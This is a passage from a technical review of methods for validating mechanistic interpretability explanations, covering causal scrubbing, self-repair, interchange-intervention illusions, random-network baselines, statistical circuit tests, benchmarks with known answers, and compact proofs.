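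Some false explanations pass causal scrubbing. The method checks only which inputs a component treats as equivalent, so it can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. For example, adding two numbers produces a carry from the units column exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than the last digit of the first number. A component that compares those two digits would therefore allow the same swaps as one that holds the carry. An explanation can also score well by omitting part of the network. A network may have one component that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it would mislead. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing component only makes the output worse, so an explanation that ignores it can look complete.

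In later comments on the post, one of the researchers admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris described the main contribution as negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Whether he is right depends on how much performance an explanation has to recover, and nobody has justified a threshold.

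### Roles and the connections between them

An interchange intervention is meant to change the network's answer to a particular value, whereas causal scrubbing is meant to leave it unchanged. The interchange intervention therefore gives better evidence of a part's role, rather than just its relevance. Hu and colleagues, who distinguished role from relevance, also recommend testing how the roles depend on one another by disturbing one part or path and measuring the intermediate values that should change if the explanation is correct.

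In 47 + 38, for example, one could change only the activations that supposedly pass the units digits to the carry group, giving them the values they have in 41 + 38. Since 1 + 8 needs no carry, the carry group should switch from 1 to 0, and the answer should change from 85 to 75. The last digit should stay at 5, because the network computes it along another path. If the answer changed to 75 but the carry group still held a 1, the explanation would be wrong about how the network produces the answer, even though it predicted the right output.

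### When later parts compensate

When removing a part of a language model changes nothing, the part often still matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raised the score of the model's answer and by how much the score fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

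Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 raised the answer's score by more than it normally does. They called this the Hydra effect. Switching off random units during training would encourage a network to develop backups, but this model was trained without that.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They measured it as

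self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so the model did better without the head.

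Much of this may happen without any backup. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it changes the scale by a factor of 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

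The size of the rescaling also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in a small Pythia model, researchers looked at the tokens to which the head contributed most. Setting its output to zero shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shrank the stream on 91 percent of them. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the removed part is irrelevant, that another part has compensated, or that rescaling has amplified the remaining signals.

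### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which redundancy misleads both people who use ablation and people who prefer simple explanations. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing one node never changes the output, so someone who tests the nodes separately might conclude that neither matters. Someone looking for the smallest circuit that does the task would choose A alone or B alone, and either choice would leave out half of the mechanism.

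Setting a node to the value it would have on another input reveals the truth:

| | Network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every row. Testing more ordinary inputs wouldn't have distinguished the three circuits, because they always agree on those inputs. We knew which interventions to try here, but finding the ones that expose a backup is much harder in a large model, where the backup may operate only on certain inputs.

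### Patching through a dormant pathway

Interventions can also make a network do something it doesn't normally do. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this can happen when researchers patch a direction in a layer's activations instead of whole units. A small network like the one they use shows how. It has three hidden units, and its output should be 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't:

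- Unit 1 equals the carry, but nothing later reads it.
- Unit 2 is always 0. Later layers would respond to it if it changed.
- Unit 3 equals the carry, and later layers read it.

The output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. The three units are (0, 0, 0) without a carry and (1, 0, 1) with one. Suppose a researcher thinks the average of units 1 and 2 represents the carry. That average is 0 without a carry and 0.5 with one, so it tracks the carry. To patch the average, the researcher raises both units by the same amount until it reaches 0.5, which changes (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as predicted.

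The prediction succeeds, but the explanation is false. The carry normally reaches the output through unit 3, which the patch didn't touch. The patch used the information in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which is normally inactive. Even perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the critics' definition of an illusion also covers good explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the critics trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition is reasonable. Suppose two units both hold the carry, and later layers respond only when both are on. Patching either unit alone does nothing, while patching both changes the output. It would be wrong to dismiss that result just because it combines two parts that do nothing separately.

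On normal runs, two units that both hold the carry change whenever it does, but the patch in the three-unit network works through a unit that never changes. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether the part that produces the effect varies with the variable on normal runs, and whether the patched activations resemble any that occur on those runs, as the state (0.5, 0.5, 0) does not.

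### Comparing with a random network

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers hadn't corrected for the number of regions tested. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, hundreds may seem to respond.

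Interpretability has an obvious substitute for the salmon, which is a network with random weights. If a method finds an equally good explanation there, its success on a trained network is no evidence of anything the network learned. The test gives the method a score on the trained network and on B random ones. If k of the random networks score at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

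With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this to linear probes:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT, an older language model) | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| The part of speech of a word (BERT) | Effects look large | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
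| The location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Even the input embeddings are much better | The final layers are clearly better |

Probes succeed on random networks because these networks still pass on information about their input. If a review contains "terrible", the word leaves a trace in a random network's activations, and a probe can learn to associate that trace with bad reviews. In the test with places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe placed after the random layers still explained about 38 percent.

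BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but the comparison shows that a probe can't establish that they computed it. To learn what the network does, researchers should compare the probe's accuracy on trained layers with its accuracy on random ones rather than with guessing.

This control would have exposed the non-linear alignment maps that fitted untrained language models perfectly. But passing it shows only that the method doesn't find the same algorithm in every network. For example, carrying and rounding could both fit a trained network much better than they fit a random one.

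Comparisons other than full randomisation are also useful. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block contributes, and examining a partly trained network can show whether the structure appears along with the ability it is meant to explain. Many of these checks take little enough compute to run on large models. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

### Statistical tests of circuits

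*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. If a circuit does everything the model does on a task, the circuit and the model should each beat the other on about half of the examples. If nothing outside the circuit helps with the task, the score of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score. If every connection in the circuit is needed, removing one should do more damage than removing a random connection that the researchers added to the circuit.

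They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were in networks that researchers had built to run known programs. The other four came from trained transformers: one continued repeated patterns, one predicted variable names in code documentation, one chose between two names, and one completed "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing useful remains without it | Every connection needed |
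|---|---|---|---|
| Both built networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated patterns | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict enough to treat a circuit as different from the model if it scores even slightly lower on every example. Each circuit that failed all three still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for years, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

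Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes the first two when they fail to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The results also concern where the computation happens, not which algorithm the circuit uses. For example, a circuit with no unnecessary connections could still add by carrying or by rounding.

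### Systems with known answers

Researchers can test whether a method discovers the truth by applying it to a system they already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" They simulated the chip used in an early Atari console and treated three games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviours. Then they analysed the chip the way neuroscientists analyse brains.

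One experiment disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. The transistors perform small, general operations that many programs can use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude from this result that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The experiment correctly identified which transistors mattered to which game, but not what those transistors did. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed some structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

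This is a strong warning about ablation. It applies less directly to interventions for which the explanation predicts an exact new output, because the paper did not test those.

David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The two built networks that Shi and colleagues tested came from Tracr. One reverses a list, and the other calculates the proportion of its input that is the letter x. Both networks' circuits passed every test, which is reassuring because a useful test must not reject correct circuits.

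But Shi and colleagues took the correct circuits from the compiler, so they didn't measure how often a researcher would have found them. Two networks are also too few to estimate a success rate. A procedure that accepted correct circuits only half the time would accept both in one experiment out of four. To judge how strongly a pass supports a circuit, we also need to know how often incorrect circuits pass.

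Success on compiled networks may not fully carry over to trained ones. A compiler stores each variable separately and adds nothing the program doesn't need, whereas trained networks can store several variables in the same units and contain backups and leftovers from other tasks. We would expect the difference between the built and trained circuits in Shi's results if trained networks are messier, but also if the published circuits are incomplete. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the correct circuits for the trained models.

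InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, is meant to reduce this difference. Its networks get their weights from training that also rewards them for responding to interventions as a chosen algorithm would. They are more realistic than compiled networks, but their training, unlike ordinary training, pushes them towards an algorithm that people can understand.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, separately compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables, mostly in ordinary language models. Among the methods for finding variables, distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. These rankings help researchers choose between methods, but nobody knows the true algorithms of the ordinary models, so a high rank doesn't show how often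 a method finds them. Distributed alignment search is also trained on the intervention results it has to reproduce, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with finding the true algorithm.

If a method fails on a network whose algorithm we know, we have little reason to trust it elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence than failure, and it gets weaker the less the test network resembles the one we want to explain. The small transformers that Makou and colleagues used to check their own tests are a useful compromise, because their weights came from training rather than a compiler.

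### Axioms for an explanation

An explanation can fail as a whole even if each of its steps tests well separately. If each of ten steps is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 82 percent of the time. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for testing steps both separately and in sequence. Applying these conditions requires two translations, one from activations into the explanation's terms and one back.

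| Condition | What the researcher does | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the explanation from the input up to a given step | The network's state at that point |
| Component equivalence | Runs only that step, starting from the network's real state | The network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | Puts the explanation's result for all the steps so far into the network | The network's final answer |
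| Component replaceability | Puts the result of only that step into the network | The network's final answer |

By these standards, the original evidence for the Clock algorithm in modular addition was incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the original analysis tested the components but not how much error accumulates over the whole sequence of steps.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem. Each input is a formula like "(x or y) and (y or not z)", but with ten bracketed clauses and up to five variables. The network has to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Five variables allow 32 choices, so trying them all is practical. By their account, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular choices make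 true. If any of these neurons is active enough, the network answers yes.

The explanation of the first layer matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas, if we ignore the order of the two terms in a clause. With 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is therefore below about 4 in 100,000. Replacing the first layer with the explanation's version changed the final answer on at most 4.2 percent of formulas.

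For the second layer they compared two explanations. The simple one lists, for each neuron, the choices that activate it. The detailed one also allows some choices to make a neuron less active. These are the estimated upper limits on their error rates:

| | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's answer when substituted | 0.29% | 1.28% |

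The detailed explanation describes the neurons better, but the simple one preserves the network's output more often, so someone who tested only the output would have preferred the less accurate account of the network's internal state. The conditions reveal this conflict but don't determine which explanation is better.

The low error rates in the second row also depend on a choice in the translation. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but when they put the explanation's results back into the network, they gave each active neuron a value of 2. Without this increase, the substitution changed the answer on about 13.5 percent of formulas for the simple explanation and 24.9 percent for the detailed one. The network seems to use how active the neurons are, which an explanation in terms of "active" and "inactive" leaves out.

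These axioms alone don't prove anything about the network. Researchers estimate the error rates from samples, and the estimates hold for formulas drawn in the same way. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but allow that they may not be sufficient. Two explanations can also satisfy them within a given tolerance. For example, both accounts of the second layer pass if we accept errors of up to a third on the neurons and 2 percent on the answers.

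### What a proof establishes

Compact proofs use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain level. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced them in 2024 for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that explanations closer to how the network actually works gave better guarantees.

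This is a demanding test, because a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to a logit, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and usually add up to about 0.1 or less. But a proof that uses only their maximum size has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the network gets the answer right. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such patternless errors as a main obstacle to the method. A failed proof is therefore not good evidence that the explanation is wrong, particularly for a large network, which has many more small contributions to bound.

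A successful proof establishes the minimum accuracy and the facts about the weights that it uses. For instance, a proof for the network that picks the largest number might use the fact that the network always attends more to larger numbers, which a computer can check directly. A proof is better evidence than a sample of interventions because it covers every input in the stated range.

A proof of a network's accuracy doesn't show that the network has only one algorithm, because two valid proofs can use different facts about the same weights. Suppose someone used the explanation that a network carries digits to prove that it gets at least 99 percent of sums right. The proof would establish that level of accuracy, but it wouldn't rule out an equally good proof based on rounding unless it also proved something about the network's intermediate values that contradicts the rounding explanation.
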